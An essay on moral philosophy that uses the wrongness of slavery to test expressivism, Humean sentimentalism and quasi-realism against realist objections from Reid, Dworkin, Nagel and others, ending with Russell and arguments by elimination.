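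The difficulty comes when people mix moral claims with ordinary ones, as in "either slavery is wrong or my grandfather was a liar". To explain every inconsistency by a single attitude, Schroeder has to say that ordinary beliefs also consist in being for something. Believing that the ship has sailed is then, roughly, being for proceeding as if it has. This is a strange result for a theory whose founders wanted to separate moral judgments from beliefs. In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder predicted that the approach would run into further trouble with tenses, as in "slavery was wrong in Rome", and with words such as "must" and "might", and that this would count against expressivism.

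Other expressivists reject Schroeder's demand for a single attitude. Alex Silk, following a suggestion of Dreier's, starts from preference. If I rank freeing slaves above keeping them, I can't also rank keeping them at least as high, because no ranking allows both. Hybrid theorists hold that a moral sentence expresses both an attitude and a belief, and they use the belief to explain the sentence's logical relations. On one version, if I disapprove of whatever degrades people, my "slavery is wrong" also means that slavery degrades people, and line 1 means that if slavery degrades people, so does helping slave traders. But the planter may disapprove of different things, so our beliefs may not contradict each other, which brings back something like Moore's problem. Hybrid theorists can avoid this by giving "wrong" the same descriptive meaning for everyone.

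Even a complete logic of attitudes might leave a problem about reasoning. Suppose a woman trusts Parliament and believes that if the slave trade is wrong, Parliament will abolish it. She then comes to think the trade is wrong and concludes that Parliament will abolish it. Cian Dorr objected in 2002 that, if expressivism is correct, she has formed a belief about the future because her feelings changed, which looks like wishful thinking. Some expressivists reply that they need only explain why her premises commit her to the conclusion. Mark van Roojen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's articles on the subject, doubts that this is enough. Logic can show that she can't consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion, but which of these three opinions she should give up depends on her evidence, and it isn't clear what counts as evidence for an attitude.

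The debate remains open. Expressivists can represent moral arguments well, and the disagreement in attitude that Stevenson described is real. But they have not agreed on why moral arguments are valid. Cognitivists can explain this more simply, because they hold that moral opinions are beliefs, and the premises of a valid argument cannot all be true if its conclusion is false.

### Condemning and disliking

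An expressivist also has to say which attitude a moral judgment expresses. If a merchant hates the smell of slave ships but would be content if they docked further down the river, his dislike isn't moral condemnation. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, give the example of a fan who boos her own team for playing badly but doesn't disagree with someone who thinks the team is morally blameless.

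David Merli has argued that any account of which attitude a moral judgment expresses will be either too narrow or too broad. Gibbard, for instance, ties the judgment that an act is wrong to resentment and guilt. But people could use "wrong" much as we do, and argue about much the same actions, yet respond to wrongdoers with contempt and to their own wrongdoing with shame. We would still take them to be disagreeing with us about what is wrong, so Gibbard's account is too narrow. An account that allows any sort of disdain is too broad, because people can disdain a bad haircut without thinking it morally wrong.

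Björnsson and McPherson answer that moral condemnation is a cluster of things that normally go together. The person who condemns is averse to the action. She accepts the judgment, rather than merely feeling that the act was wrong. She is ready to argue with people who reject it. Her grounds are that someone has intentionally harmed others, risked harming them, or crossed a boundary that helps people cooperate. She is also disposed to what they call social hostility, which ranges from withholding small kindnesses to shunning or violence, and she may extend it to people who see nothing wrong in the act.

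They think these features belong together because condemnation helps people cooperate. If others share my hostility to someone who harms people, he has more to lose, and each of us runs less risk in opposing him. A critic who hates a play judges it mainly by how it strikes her. She may advise her friends not to go, but she doesn't usually shun people who enjoyed it.

Someone can lack part of the cluster and still make moral judgments, as a clogged heart is still a heart. A cynic who no longer cares about what he calls wrong can therefore still be making moral judgments. The account is less definite about people who think harm is wrong only when it befalls a religious or genetic elite. Björnsson and McPherson say we may waver between thinking such people have a mistaken morality and thinking they have none. Many defenders of slavery held views close to this. But abolitionists argued with them,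 and some defenders answered in moral terms, which on this account is a good reason to treat the dispute as a moral one.

Björnsson and McPherson admit that the account depends on guesses about human psychology that need testing. The account also makes the logical problem harder, because if two people can judge slavery wrong without sharing any particular attitude, a clash between attitudes cannot always explain moral disagreement. Björnsson and McPherson reply that a logic of attitudes has to explain only how one person's judgments fit together, and that when two people mean the same thing by "wrong" is a separate question.

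### Which of these problems Hume faces

Moore's objection refutes Hume if he thought that "slavery is wrong" merely reports the speaker's own blame, but it does not apply if the planter and his critic are both talking about the same spectator.

The problems with "if" and "not" arise only if Hume was a non-cognitivist. If he thought that a moral judgment was a belief about what would arouse disapproval, or a belief copied from the feeling, then "slavery is wrong" has the same content in both lines of the argument. His defenders might add, following Olson, that Hume was describing the mind and had no theory of moral sentences. But people also reason silently, so the problem arises for thoughts as well. Someone can think "if generosity is a vice, then so is charity" without disapproving of generosity. On Chamberlain's reading, they presumably imagine disapproving of it. Chamberlain would then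 have to explain why an imagined feeling and a real one should together commit anyone to a third feeling.

Any reading of Hume needs an account of what makes disapproval moral. Even if a moral judgment is a belief about what a spectator would disapprove of, that belief is about a particular kind of disapproval. Hume thought that we feel moral disapproval when we consider a character apart from our own interest. This excludes a planter's rage at a runaway slave, but it doesn't separate blame from taste, because Hume thought that we correct our judgments of beauty in much the same way. He also counted Cleanthes's liveliness at a party among his merits. A dull guest displeases everyone who takes the common point of view, but nobody thinks he has done anything wrong. So a Humean who wants to say that a slave owner wrongs people, and not only that he has a disagreeable character, needs a more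 specific feeling than Hume's disapproval. The obvious candidate is the resentment that Smith's spectator feels on the victim's behalf.

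## Would slavery have been right if people had felt differently?

A Humean may condemn slavery out of resentment on the victims' behalf, but people might never have felt that resentment. Reid raised this kind of objection at the end of his chapter on moral approval (published in modernised English by Early Modern Texts). He argued that if a moral judgment is only a feeling, then principles we think binding on every intelligent being depend on how the human mind happens to be structured. If that structure changed, virtue could become vice and vice virtue, and beings with different minds might even have opposite standards of good and evil. Reid did not mention slavery here, but his argument seems to imply that, on this view, slavery would have been right if human nature had led everyone to approve of it.

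### How much Hume accepted

Hume had accepted much of this nearly fifty years earlier. In a letter to Francis Hutcheson of 16 March 1740, when he was preparing Book 3 of the *Treatise* for publication, he wished "from my Heart" that he could avoid concluding that morality, if determined by sentiment alone, "regards only human Nature & human Life". He argued that reason is the same in all rational beings, but we can learn only from experience whether other beings share our feelings, and we have no experience of beings superior to us. Such beings may have given us moral feelings, like bodily sensations, to guide our lives without having any themselves.

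This question was awkward for Hutcheson, who thought our moral sense was what we should expect a benevolent God to give us. Reid saw the same difficulty and counted it against Hume, because on Hume's view we can learn nothing about God's character from our ideas of right and wrong.

At the end of the first appendix to the second *Enquiry*, Hume contrasted the standards of reason and taste. The standard of reason rests on the nature of things, and he thought not even God could alter it. Taste includes our sense of vice and virtue. Its standard comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals", and so ultimately from the God who gave each kind of being its nature. Hume applied this to Cicero's speeches against Verres, a corrupt Roman governor. Cicero could describe rage and cruelty on one side and innocent suffering on the other, but the wickedness appears only to a being with the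 right sort of mind.

So Hume accepted that differently constituted beings could have a different moral standard. But in the letter and the appendix, he did not draw Reid's further conclusion that vice itself would become virtue if our feelings changed. Reid's chapter suggests why the two claims are different. He granted that all our judgments, including those about shapes and numbers, depend on the structure of our minds. A differently structured mind might never make a particular judgment, but that wouldn't make the judgment false. Reid thought Hume could not say this about morals, because feelings are neither true nor false.

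### Blackburn's reply

Simon Blackburn tries to answer no without giving up the view that moral judgments express attitudes. Dohrn (2018), in *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, quotes his discussion of the sentence "If we had different attitudes it would not be wrong to kick dogs". According to Blackburn, anyone who asserts this is making the moral claim that our reaction makes kicking dogs wrong. He finds the claim absurd, because the dogs' pain is what makes it wrong to kick them.

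"If everyone approved of slavery, it would be right" is itself a moral claim, so we can ask whether we accept it. In a world where everyone approves of slavery, enslaved people are still whipped and their children are still sold. When we imagine that world, we judge it with the feelings we have now, so we disapprove of slavery there too.

Suppose a planter invents a drug that makes people approve of slavery, and pours it into every reservoir. If slavery were wrong only because people disapproved of it, he would have ended the wrong without freeing anyone. Most of us would say that slavery was still wrong, and that drugging people was a further wrong.

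Sinclair (2008) argues in *Free Thinking for Expressivists* that we have attitudes towards ways of forming moral opinions as well as towards actions. For example, we tend to trust opinions that come from sympathy and distrust those that come from fear or prejudice. Someone who says that slavery would be wrong whatever we thought of it rejects any way of judging slavery that depends on our own opinion of it. Sinclair allows that he would call torture right if he suddenly became enthusiastic about it, but the judgment would be misguided because torture would hurt as much as before.

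### Two formulas

This reply suits an expressivist. A Humean who thinks "slavery is wrong" is true because of how spectators would feel must also decide which spectators count when we talk about an imagined world. Dohrn distinguishes two answers, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Yablo.

Let @ be the actual world, and let F(*w*) be the features that slavery has in a world *w*, including what it does to the enslaved. Let D(*v*, F) mean that people in world *v* would disapprove of a practice with those features if they were properly placed to judge it. For Dohrn, people are properly placed, roughly, if they know the facts, have reflected on them, have normal mental capacities, and aren't swayed by personal involvement. This is close to Hume's common point of view.

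1. Slavery is wrong in *w* if and only if D(*w*, F(*w*)).
2. Slavery is wrong in *w* if and only if D(@, F(*w*)).

We judge each world by its own inhabitants' responses under the first formula, but by our actual responses under the second.

In an imagined world *s*, the plantations are exactly like those of Jamaica in 1750, so F(*s*) is the same as F(@). The people of *s* approve of slavery even when they are properly placed. The enslaved approve too, though they hate being whipped, much as a patient may hate the dentist's drill but approve of dentistry.

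| | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | We disapprove, so slavery is wrong | We disapprove, so slavery is wrong |
| World *s* | Its people approve, so slavery is not wrong | We disapprove of what happens there, so slavery is wrong |

The formulas agree about the actual world, so we can only choose between them by considering imaginary worlds. Reid's objection defeats formula 1 but not formula 2.

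Formula 2 still lets the feelings of the enslaved matter, as most critics of slavery would want. If people in another world felt no pain from whipping and did not mind being sold, slavery would have different features there, and we might judge it differently. But how observers in that world feel about slavery makes no difference.

Yablo's example is the word "oval", which we use for things that look egg-shaped to us. If our eyesight had been so different that eggs looked square, eggs would still have been oval, because they would have had the same shape. Our eyesight only picks out that shape from countless others, most of which don't interest us. Dohrn thinks our emotions pick out wrong actions in the same way. A stranger without our feelings could learn which actions we call wrong, but wouldn't see why we group them together.

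Formula 1 seems to fit other words too. Dohrn observes that brownies would not have been sweet if our taste had been different. Yet someone could copy Blackburn's reply and insist that brownies are sweet because of their sugar, not our reaction. Blackburn therefore needs a reason to treat wrongness differently from sweetness. So does anyone who relies on formula 2, since it could also be applied to sweetness.

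The reason is probably that slavery would still harm the enslaved if everyone came to approve of it, whereas nobody would be worse off if everyone lost the taste for sugar and left brownies uneaten. Anyone who cares about the enslaved therefore has a reason to go on judging by the feelings she has now. That reason is itself a moral one, so it would not persuade the people of *s*.

### What the people of the other world could reply

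The people of *s* can use formula 2 too. For them, *s* is the actual world, so they judge our world by their responses and conclude that slavery is not wrong here either. They may even pity us because our feelings keep us from seeing this. *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of a book by Blackburn, raises the general worry that if an ethic reflects people's attitudes, different attitudes will produce different ethics, "each with an equal claim to truth". The review leaves open how much this matters, since the worry may show only that a rival to human ethics is possible in the abstract.

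It matters a good deal to a Humean who relies on formula 2. By "wrong" she means something that people with our responses would disapprove of, while people in *s* mean something that people with their responses would disapprove of. So when she says that slavery is wrong and they say that it isn't, both statements are true and they don't contradict each other. Moore's objection to subjectivism therefore applies again, this time to speakers in different worlds.

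An expressivist avoids this result, because her attitude to slavery still clashes with that of people who approve of it. She also need not grant that their ethic has an equal claim to truth, since on her view calling their opinion true would amount to sharing it. But they will say the same about her, and she knows of nothing beyond the two sets of feelings that could settle the matter. That is no reason for her to change her mind, just as a planter could return every accusation his slaves made against him without weakening theirs.

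### Does the reply explain anything?

Nick Zangwill objects that Blackburn treats a truth about the meaning of moral words as a mere moral opinion. People can reject a moral opinion and still be talking about morality, but anyone who understands the word "wrong" surely knows that thinking something wrong doesn't make it wrong.

Sinclair answers by imagining two speakers. Freddy calls actions he disapproves of "blad", and thinks an action is blad whenever he calls it so. If someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, he can only say that he disapproves of it, which gives nobody else a reason to agree. Faye uses "bland" similarly, but thinks its correct use depends on something other than her own opinion, so she can give the dog's pain as a reason. Sinclair thinks that we use moral words to coordinate our attitudes, and that only a word like Faye's can do this. On this view, denying that one's own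 opinion makes things wrong is both a moral position and a condition of using moral words.

This argument doesn't cover every kind of dependence on feeling. Sinclair admits that someone could say that an action is wrong if it makes Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, blush, and still argue with others about what is wrong. His moral view would just be implausible. Someone who thinks that slavery would be right if everyone approved of it seems to be in the same position. An expressivist can tell him that his standard is terrible, but not that he misunderstands the word "right".

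Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, finds a gap earlier in Blackburn's argument. Blackburn treats "slavery is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "if we didn't disapprove of slavery, it wouldn't be wrong". But "because" means more than this. Suppose that we must always do whatever produces the most happiness. Then if a certain act were not required, it would not produce the most happiness. Yet the act is required because it produces the most happiness, not the other way round. So Blackburn may be entitled to say that slavery would still be wrong if we approved of it, without having explained what it means to say that our disapproval doesn't make it wrong.

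Berker thinks an expressivist can fill the gap with a different use of "because", one that introduces someone's reason for an attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar". "Slavery is wrong because it causes suffering" might then express disapproval of slavery based on the suffering it causes. Berker also notes a problem for his proposal.

Carrie Jenkins made a related objection in 2005. She distinguished what it takes for something to be wrong from what it is for it to be wrong. For example, the television character Blackadder may only have to sing a song about a goblin to be funny, but what it is for him to be funny is to make us laugh. Blackburn can say that what it takes for slavery to be wrong is the suffering it causes. But if what it is for slavery to be wrong is for us to disapprove of it, its wrongness still depends on our feelings.

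Sinclair replies that expressivists explain what it is to judge something wrong, and needn't explain what it is for something to be wrong. He doubts that ordinary people who think morality is independent of our feelings have Jenkins's second question in mind. If he had to answer it, he would say that an action is wrong when the standards of a shared practice justify a certain negative attitude towards it. The purpose of the practice is to let people live together, at least without ruinous conflict and at best with whatever they value flourishing. This answer is less reassuring about slavery, because slaveholders lived together well enough among themselves. It supports condemning slavery only if the practice should serve the enslaved too, and Sinclair's account of coordination doesn't by itself show that it should.

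One might still suspect that an expressivist who says slavery would be wrong "whatever anyone felt" is talking like a realist without meaning it. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that quasi-realism is a kind of fictionalism, which means making claims about a subject without believing them. In a 2025 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz calls this suggestion bizarre but thinks Lewis had not made a silly mistake. The suggestion is at least misleading about the attitude, since a quasi-realist who condemns slavery really does oppose it.

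### Enoch's test

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch tests whether we treat a subject as objective by asking whether its claims would still be true if our beliefs and practices were different. Top hats are out of fashion but would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought them smart, whereas smoking would cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. Enoch finds it clear that discrimination against women would still be wrong if everyone accepted it, so morality seems to resemble medicine more than fashion. Children may draw a similar line. Dohrn reports findings that children tend to think a teacher can make it all right for a boy to wear a dress to school, but can't make it all right to hit another child.

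Enoch's other test starts from a joke. A child is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. Enoch compares him with a man who is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. The man's remark makes sense. Enoch explains that the child's reason for avoiding spinach is that he dislikes it, so he would lose that reason if he liked it, while the man's reason for opposing slavery doesn't depend on how he feels about it.

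An expressivist can accept this explanation. The man objects to what slavery does to other people, and in the eighteenth century it would have harmed them in the same way whether or not he objected. She will also answer Enoch's first question as he does, and so will a Humean who uses formula 2. The only views that fail his tests are formula 1 and any theory on which a society's approval makes slavery right.

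Enoch recognises that the tests don't prove realism and show only that moral judgments are meant to be objective. He makes a comparison with religious belief. A devout Catholic thinks the doctrines of the Church would be true even if nobody believed them, but this doesn't show that they are true. Enoch adds that many philosophers who reject straightforward objectivism try to pass the tests in other ways.

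### Could the Humean herself be wrong?

Realists can easily explain "I might be wrong about this" as meaning that my opinion may not match the moral facts. Blackburn explains it as a worry that some improvement, such as knowing more or thinking more carefully, would make me give up the opinion. His explanation fits many people who once accepted the slave trade without much thought. One of them could have said in 1750 that he might be wrong, and his worry would have been justified if a day on a slave ship would have changed his mind.

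Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this explanation covers many cases, but argues that it fails when the error is fundamental. Suppose a Humean's disapproval of slavery would survive every change she would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, she then has nothing left to worry about, so she can't be wrong. A man in *s* may be just as settled in his approval, but she can call him wrong because she rejects his view. She has a guarantee against fundamental error that she denies to him, and she has it only because the view is her own.

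Blackburn answered in 2009 that quasi-realists are not committed to this asymmetry. One point in his favour is that a Humean, like anyone else, doesn't know whether her opinions would survive every improvement, so she has reason to be cautious about all of them. She may also doubt her idea of what counts as an improvement. A planter might think that growing up as a master had taught him to judge slaves properly, and the Humean may have picked up some similar blindness. When she says she might be fundamentally wrong, she could be worrying that someone with better moral sensitivity would reject what she cannot help accepting.

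The difficulty with this defence is that she can only judge what counts as better by her own standards. Ridge (2015) addresses the problem on the quasi-realist's behalf in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, but some critics still think that no expressivist can coherently believe that she might be fundamentally wrong. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's charge as one of smugness, and suggests that it seems less serious once we consider what sort of vice that is. Smug people won't listen or reconsider, and realists can be smug too.

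Egan's argument does little to weaken the condemnation of slavery. The Humean can still say that both the planter and the people of *s* are wrong. But she may lose a way to describe one kind of humility about herself.

### Does the realist explain more?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics*, Reid thought that we can perceive the truth of the first principles of morals. He allowed that some beings cannot grasp moral truths, just as some cannot grasp mathematical ones, but no defect in a mind can make a truth false. On this view, the people of *s* are blind to the wrongness of slavery, which is a clearer description of their mistake than an expressivist can give. The view also accounts for the possibility that we are fundamentally wrong, since we could be blind to moral truths in the same way.

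The realist's explanation of why slavery is wrong in *s* is less impressive. Like Blackburn, she will point to the suffering there and to the masters' power. If someone asks why these make slavery wrong, Reid answers that the first principles of morals are self-evident and need not be deduced from anything else. But the people of *s* may find it self-evident that slavery is right. Reid trusted that God had given us the power to perceive right and wrong, so a realist without his faith needs another reason to think that our feelings match the moral facts and theirs don't. Enoch agrees that objectivists must explain how we know moral truths. He hopes that a general account of knowledge that doesn't come from observation, such as mathematical knowledge, will cover morals too.

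Blackburn argues that realists must also explain why two plantations exactly alike in every natural respect cannot differ morally. We know this without investigating. Yet, as *Blackburn’s Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* sets out the argument, no description of a plantation in purely natural terms entails, just by the meanings of its words, that what happens there is wrong. If wrongness is a further property that no such description entails, it is puzzling why one of the two plantations couldn't have it and the other lack it. This is less puzzling for an expressivist, because attitudes that varied between identical cases would be useless for guiding conduct. Some realists reply that wrongness is itself a natural property, though they then have to say which one.

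Some sentimentalists look for a position between these two, holding that slavery is wrong because disapproval of it is fitting, whether or not anyone disapproves. Disapproval could then be fitting in *s* even though nobody there feels it, but these sentimentalists must still explain what makes it fitting. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who defend a view they call rational sentimentalism, claim that we cannot explain when emotions such as fear, pride and amusement are fitting without referring to our own responses. Berker (2025) challenges this claim in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* If he is right, a sentimentalist might also hope to explain why it is fitting to resent a slaveholder by referring only to what the slaveholder does to the people he owns. The people of *s* could then be wrong about slavery by a standard that did not depend on their feelings or ours.

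## Can a person hold a moral opinion without believing it objectively true?

A person can hold a moral opinion without having any view about whether it is objectively true. Most people who condemn slavery have probably never asked whether its wrongness depends on human feeling. The harder case is a woman who has thought about it and says, "Slavery is wrong, but that is not objectively true." Many listeners would suspect her of taking back her condemnation. Whether she has done so depends on what she means by "not objectively true".

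### Three things she might mean

Someone who says "Slavery is wrong, but that isn't objectively true" may be a non-cognitivist, who thinks moral judgments are attitudes and so are neither true nor false. Her sentence is then consistent. She condemns slavery and adds a remark about what condemning is, as someone might cheer for a team and add that cheering isn't a statement. It is still an odd thing to say in an argument with a slaveholder, because it could make her seem less committed to the condemnation, just as adding "but a promise is only words" would make people less likely to trust a promise.

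A person who condemns slavery may mean that her judgment is true, but only because of how people respond to slavery. This is not contradictory, since people say the same about the price of diamonds, which depends on how people value them. But she has to say whose responses count. If she means the responses people actually have, she can condemn slavery even in an imagined world where everyone approves of it.

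Or she may be an error theorist and mean that "slavery is wrong" is false, in which case she contradicts herself. She can avoid this only by not meaning the first half of her sentence literally or by not believing both halves at the same time, and error theorists have tried both.

### Hume's dyers and painters

Hume thought that people who trace morality to human feeling need not condemn anything less firmly. He made the point most plainly in a note to his essay "The Sceptic". Many people in his day believed science had proved that colours lie "not in the bodies, but merely in the senses", and he thought the same was true of virtue and vice. He noted that nobody respected dyers or painters any less because of the discovery about colours, and he saw no reason why a similar discovery about morals should change what people do. Psychologists have since tried to test whether believing that morality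 depends on feeling changes how people behave. Hume himself invoked eternal laws of reason and equity when he attacked ancient slavery.

A dyer who has read about optics still rejects a badly dyed cloth and still argues with a customer about whether it is scarlet or crimson. He can do this because most people's eyes work alike. Hume saw that his comparison of virtue to color needed this condition, and wrote that there is "a sufficient uniformity in the senses and feelings of mankind" for us to reason about virtue. But in 1750 people agreed much more about scarlet than about slavery. A Humean has to say that much of the disagreement about slavery came from the conditions in which people judged it, as when two people see a cloth in different lights.

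Hume wrote only that his doctrine takes "no more" from the reality of virtue and vice than from the reality of colours. Someone who thinks physics has shown that blood isn't really red could accept the comparison and conclude that slavery isn't really wrong.

### Separate questions?

Twentieth-century philosophers turned Hume's remark into a general doctrine. A. J. Ayer compared moral judgments to exclamations in 1936. In his 1949 essay *On the Analysis of Moral Judgements*, he observed that philosophers no longer dismissed ethical statements as false or meaningless, but merely called them different from scientific ones. He argued that theories about the nature of moral judgment, including his own, are neutral about how people should act. An emotivist describes what people are doing when they condemn slavery, without implying that they should stop.

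Mackie made the same claim in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He distinguished first-order views, about what is right or wrong, from second-order views, about what moral values are and how they fit into the world, and called them "not merely distinct but completely independent". A man could have strong, conventional moral opinions while thinking of them as attitudes that he and other people happened to share, and another could reject all conventional morality while thinking its corruption an objective truth. By the same reasoning, a planter could be a firm moral realist who thinks God's law entitles him to his slaves.

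R. M. Hare doubted that the second-order question of whether values are objective was about anything. He imagined one world that has objective values and another from which they have vanished. The people in both worlds care about the same things, and Hare concluded that there was no difference at all between the two worlds. Mackie replied that in the world with objective values something "backs up and validates" some of the concern people feel, and in the other nothing does.

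Mackie seems to be right, but it is hard to see what the backing of objective values would do for anyone on a plantation. It would make an abolitionist right in a way that did not depend on anyone's feelings, including her own, and that is worth something to her. A planter who didn't care could still ignore it. In "The Sceptic", Hume described a man with "no sympathy with his fellow-creatures", admitted that his own philosophy had no remedy for such a man, and asked whether any other philosophy had one.

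### Comic strips and slavery

People who think a moral opinion needs no objective truth often compare morals with taste. In the blog post *If there is no Objective Moral Truth*, a writer called Barry responds to critics who asked how, without objective moral truth, he could know that it is bad to be unkind or unjust. He says he doesn't "know" it, any more than he knows that *Peanuts* is a better comic strip than *Hi & Lois*. It is his opinion, based on a great deal of thought and experience, and he would argue for it and expect most thoughtful people to agree. He adds that his critics can't demonstrate an objective moral truth to a sceptic, so their belief in one is just another opinion.

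The comparison shows that an opinion can be sincere, considered and open to argument even if the person who holds it doesn't think it objectively true. One of Barry's readers asked what his thought and experience were about. With *Peanuts* they are presumably about the drawing and the jokes, and with unkindness they are about what happens to the people treated unkindly, not about Barry's own feelings in either case.

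Moral opinions differ from tastes in how we treat people who disagree. In *Objectivity and Truth*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996) gives the example of someone who calls soccer a worthless game. He may admit, on reflection, that this is only his taste, and that people with different tastes don't share his reason not to watch it. A critic of slavery doesn't excuse a planter because his tastes differ from hers, and she wants a law to stop him.

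An opponent of slavery wants a law against it because of what the planter does to the people he owns. She can give that reason whether or not she believes moral truths are objective, though some people conclude that she needs an objective truth before she may impose her view on anyone. If the planter objects that nobody should impose a mere opinion on others, he is also offering a moral opinion, and he violates it when he has people whipped.

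### Is denying objectivity a moral claim?

Dworkin rejected the idea that we can deny that morality is objective and still keep our moral opinions unchanged. He called people who attempt this "archimedeans" because they claim to stand outside morality and judge it as a whole. They agree that slavery is wrong but deny that it is objectively wrong.

Dworkin asked what words like "really" and "objectively" add to a moral judgment. In his example, someone who calls abortion objectively wrong means that its wrongness isn't a matter of taste and would remain if nobody believed in it. If she calls it universally wrong, she means that it is wrong for people of every culture, and if she calls it absolutely wrong, that nothing could outweigh its wrongness. These are all moral claims, so anyone who denies them takes a moral position. By this argument, someone who says that slavery is wrong but not objectively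 wrong implies that it was not morally objectionable in societies that approved of it.

He also explained why people say such things. Many of them feel that it is arrogant, when cultures differ so much, to claim that everyone who disagrees with them is mistaken, yet they can't believe that nothing is wrong with genocide. By giving up only the claim that their convictions are objectively true, they hope to be modest and still condemn genocide as strongly as before. Dworkin pointed out that the worry about arrogance is itself a moral one. In the case of slavery it is also strange, since it gives more weight to the slaveholders' culture than to the people they enslaved.

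Dworkin found no non-moral reading of "objectively" that his opponents could use. The word might mean that moral properties act directly on our nerves, through special particles that he mockingly called "morons", but nobody who condemns genocide means that. Or it might mean that wrongness belongs to an action in itself, as chemical properties belong to a metal, rather than being a power to provoke reactions, like the disgustingness of rotten eggs. Dworkin replied that this too is a moral dispute. If the wickedness of genocide consisted in most people's reactions, genocide would stop being wicked once it no longer revolted them. A Humean who ties wickedness to our actual responses avoids this result, but her reason for doing so is moral, as Dworkin would expect.

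Dworkin's argument is less successful against non-cognitivists. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2011), he imagined four people discussing abortion. One thinks it is always prohibited, another that it is sometimes required, and a third that it isn't a moral decision at all, because a fetus is like an appendix. The fourth says the others are all mistaken, because there are no values in the universe and they are just venting their emotions. Dworkin had argued in his 1996 essay that a sceptic like this isn't neutral, since he implies that nobody should demand or oppose an abortion on moral grounds.

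But Dworkin's sceptic combines two incompatible ideas, that people making moral judgments are only venting their emotions and that they are mistaken about what the universe contains. People who are only venting make no such mistake, any more than a booing crowd does. They are mistaken only if they meant to describe something that isn't there. An error theorist thinks they did, so he does have to tell the abolitionist that her opinion is false. An emotivist can tell her that she is expressing an attitude, and then express the same attitude himself.

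In a reply to Dworkin, Blackburn (1996) claimed to have been making Dworkin's central point since 1980. Both think that "slavery is bad" and "it is really true that slavery is bad" come to the same thing. But if "really" and "objectively" only repeat or emphasise a moral opinion, an expressivist has no reason to object to them. "Expressivists aren't in favor of genocide", Blackburn wrote. He is trying to explain what kind of judgment a moral judgment is and, unlike Dworkin, doesn't think the explanation requires anyone to revise their morals. He suspected Dworkin of still taking "objectively" to mean something more than emphasis.

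If Blackburn is right, an expressivist should avoid the sentence "Slavery is wrong, but that is not objectively true." Most people would think she was conceding that slavery was acceptable in Rome, which she doesn't believe. She would do better to say that slavery is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, and that in saying so she expresses an attitude.

### Which are we surer of?

Dworkin also argued that no sceptic could have good enough reasons, because a sceptic's premises could not be more plausible than the beliefs they would require us to abandon, among them that it is wrong to enslave a race (quoted in Otsuka's review for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service). The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues similarly in *The Last Word*. He says the claim that it is ultimately meaningless to ask what we should do must "compete head-to-head" with particular claims about what we should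 do (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nagel on Ethics*).

This is a good argument against anyone who asks us to stop believing that slavery is wrong. Hume doesn't ask that, so a Humean can be as certain that slavery is wrong as Nagel is. In his *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, Blackburn complains that Nagel wins this argument and then claims to have shown more. He describes a ladder of claims that starts with a plain opinion, such as that slavery is wrong. Above it come "it is true that slavery is wrong" and "it is really a fact that slavery is wrong", and at the top is a claim about an independent order of values with which our minds are in harmony. If each rung only repeats the one below, climbing the ladder adds nothing to the original opinion. If the top rung does add something, being certain that slavery is wrong doesn't make us certain of the addition.

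Nagel also argues that making decisions forces us to ask what we objectively should do, because we can notice our own desires and so have to choose whether to act on them. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a defence of moral realism written for the online forum LessWrong, argues similarly that when we are unsure whether eating meat is wrong, we are trying to discover the answer, and that deliberating would make no sense if the answer were whatever we said it was.

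This is a fair description of deliberating. A woman in London who wonders whether to give up sugar thinks about the plantation, and examining her own feelings wouldn't help her. But a Humean can explain this without moral realism. She is looking for facts that would settle her attitude, such as how many people die to produce the sugar, and she may well discover some she didn't expect.

Nagel's idea of objectivity is fairly modest. He doesn't think it requires moral facts that act on us as physical objects do. We count the answers in mathematics as objective because we have reliable methods of finding them, and he thinks we can learn whether morality has such methods only by trying to reason about it. Hume offered the common point of view as something like a method, though it is controversial. If it works well enough, "slavery is wrong" might count as objective in Nagel's sense even though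 it depends on human feeling.

### Russell and wanton cruelty

Bertrand Russell is the best-known example of someone who held firm moral opinions while denying that values are objective. He was unhappy with the result and could not believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he disliked it.

Russell's theory that ethical statements express desires did not require him to believe that cruelty is wrong only because he disliked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with the exclamation "Oh to be in England now that April's here!" We can infer that the speaker wants to be in England, but she hasn't stated that she does. In the same way, someone who calls cruelty wrong shows that he dislikes it, but he doesn't state that he does or give his dislike as the reason it is wrong. Russell could have explained what was wrong with cruelty by citing what it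 does to the victim. He seems to have confused expressing a dislike of cruelty with condemning cruelty because he disliked it.

Russell may also have wanted something to back up his dislike of cruelty, in Mackie's sense, so that people who enjoy it would be mistaken and not merely different from him. His theory could not give him that. But he campaigned against war into his nineties, so his doubts about objective values evidently did not stop him from holding strong moral opinions. Pigden (2004), in *Bertrand Russell*, reports that in extreme old age Russell wrote that he did not "think very well" of what he had said on ethics.

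### Arguing by elimination

Realists who write online still raise the objection that troubled Russell, often by eliminating the alternatives. If "slavery is wrong" is not objectively true, they argue, it must be false, neither true nor false, or true only because of somebody's attitude. None of these seems right to them, so they conclude that it is objectively true. They add that we have to trust how things seem after careful thought, because our most basic beliefs, such as that a statement and its denial can't both be true, have no other support.

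Their critics reply that our moral intuitions are harder to check than our other ones. If I think I see a table, I can touch it, and people who kept seeing things that weren't there would have had trouble surviving. We have no similar test for whether torture is wrong, and people with false moral beliefs may have had just as many children as people with true ones. The fact that moral sentences have the same grammar as factual ones doesn't prove much either, since grammar doesn't always match reality. For example, the Spanish word for the moon is feminine, but the moon isn't female.

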